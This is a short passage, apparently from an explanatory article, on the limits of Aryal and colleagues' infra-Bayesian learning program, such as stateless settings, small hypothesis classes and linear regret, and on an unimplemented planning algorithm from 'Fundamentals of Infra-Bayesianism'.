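The program can't yet handle laws like these, because it works only on problems without states, where only what the agent has learned carries over from one choice to the next. It also needs a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (such as using neural networks to estimate values) to future work, and say that some extensions are already under way. Their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the agent has no proven regret rates like those of the robust bandit learners.

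*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm that the program does not implement. It finds an optimal policy over a fixed number of steps when the agent can see the state and a credal set governs each transition, as in the tiger law. Implementing it would let an agent plan ahead under a partial law, but the agent would still have to learn which law holds. No independent replication of the 2026 experiments, and no later program that removes these limits, appears to have been published.
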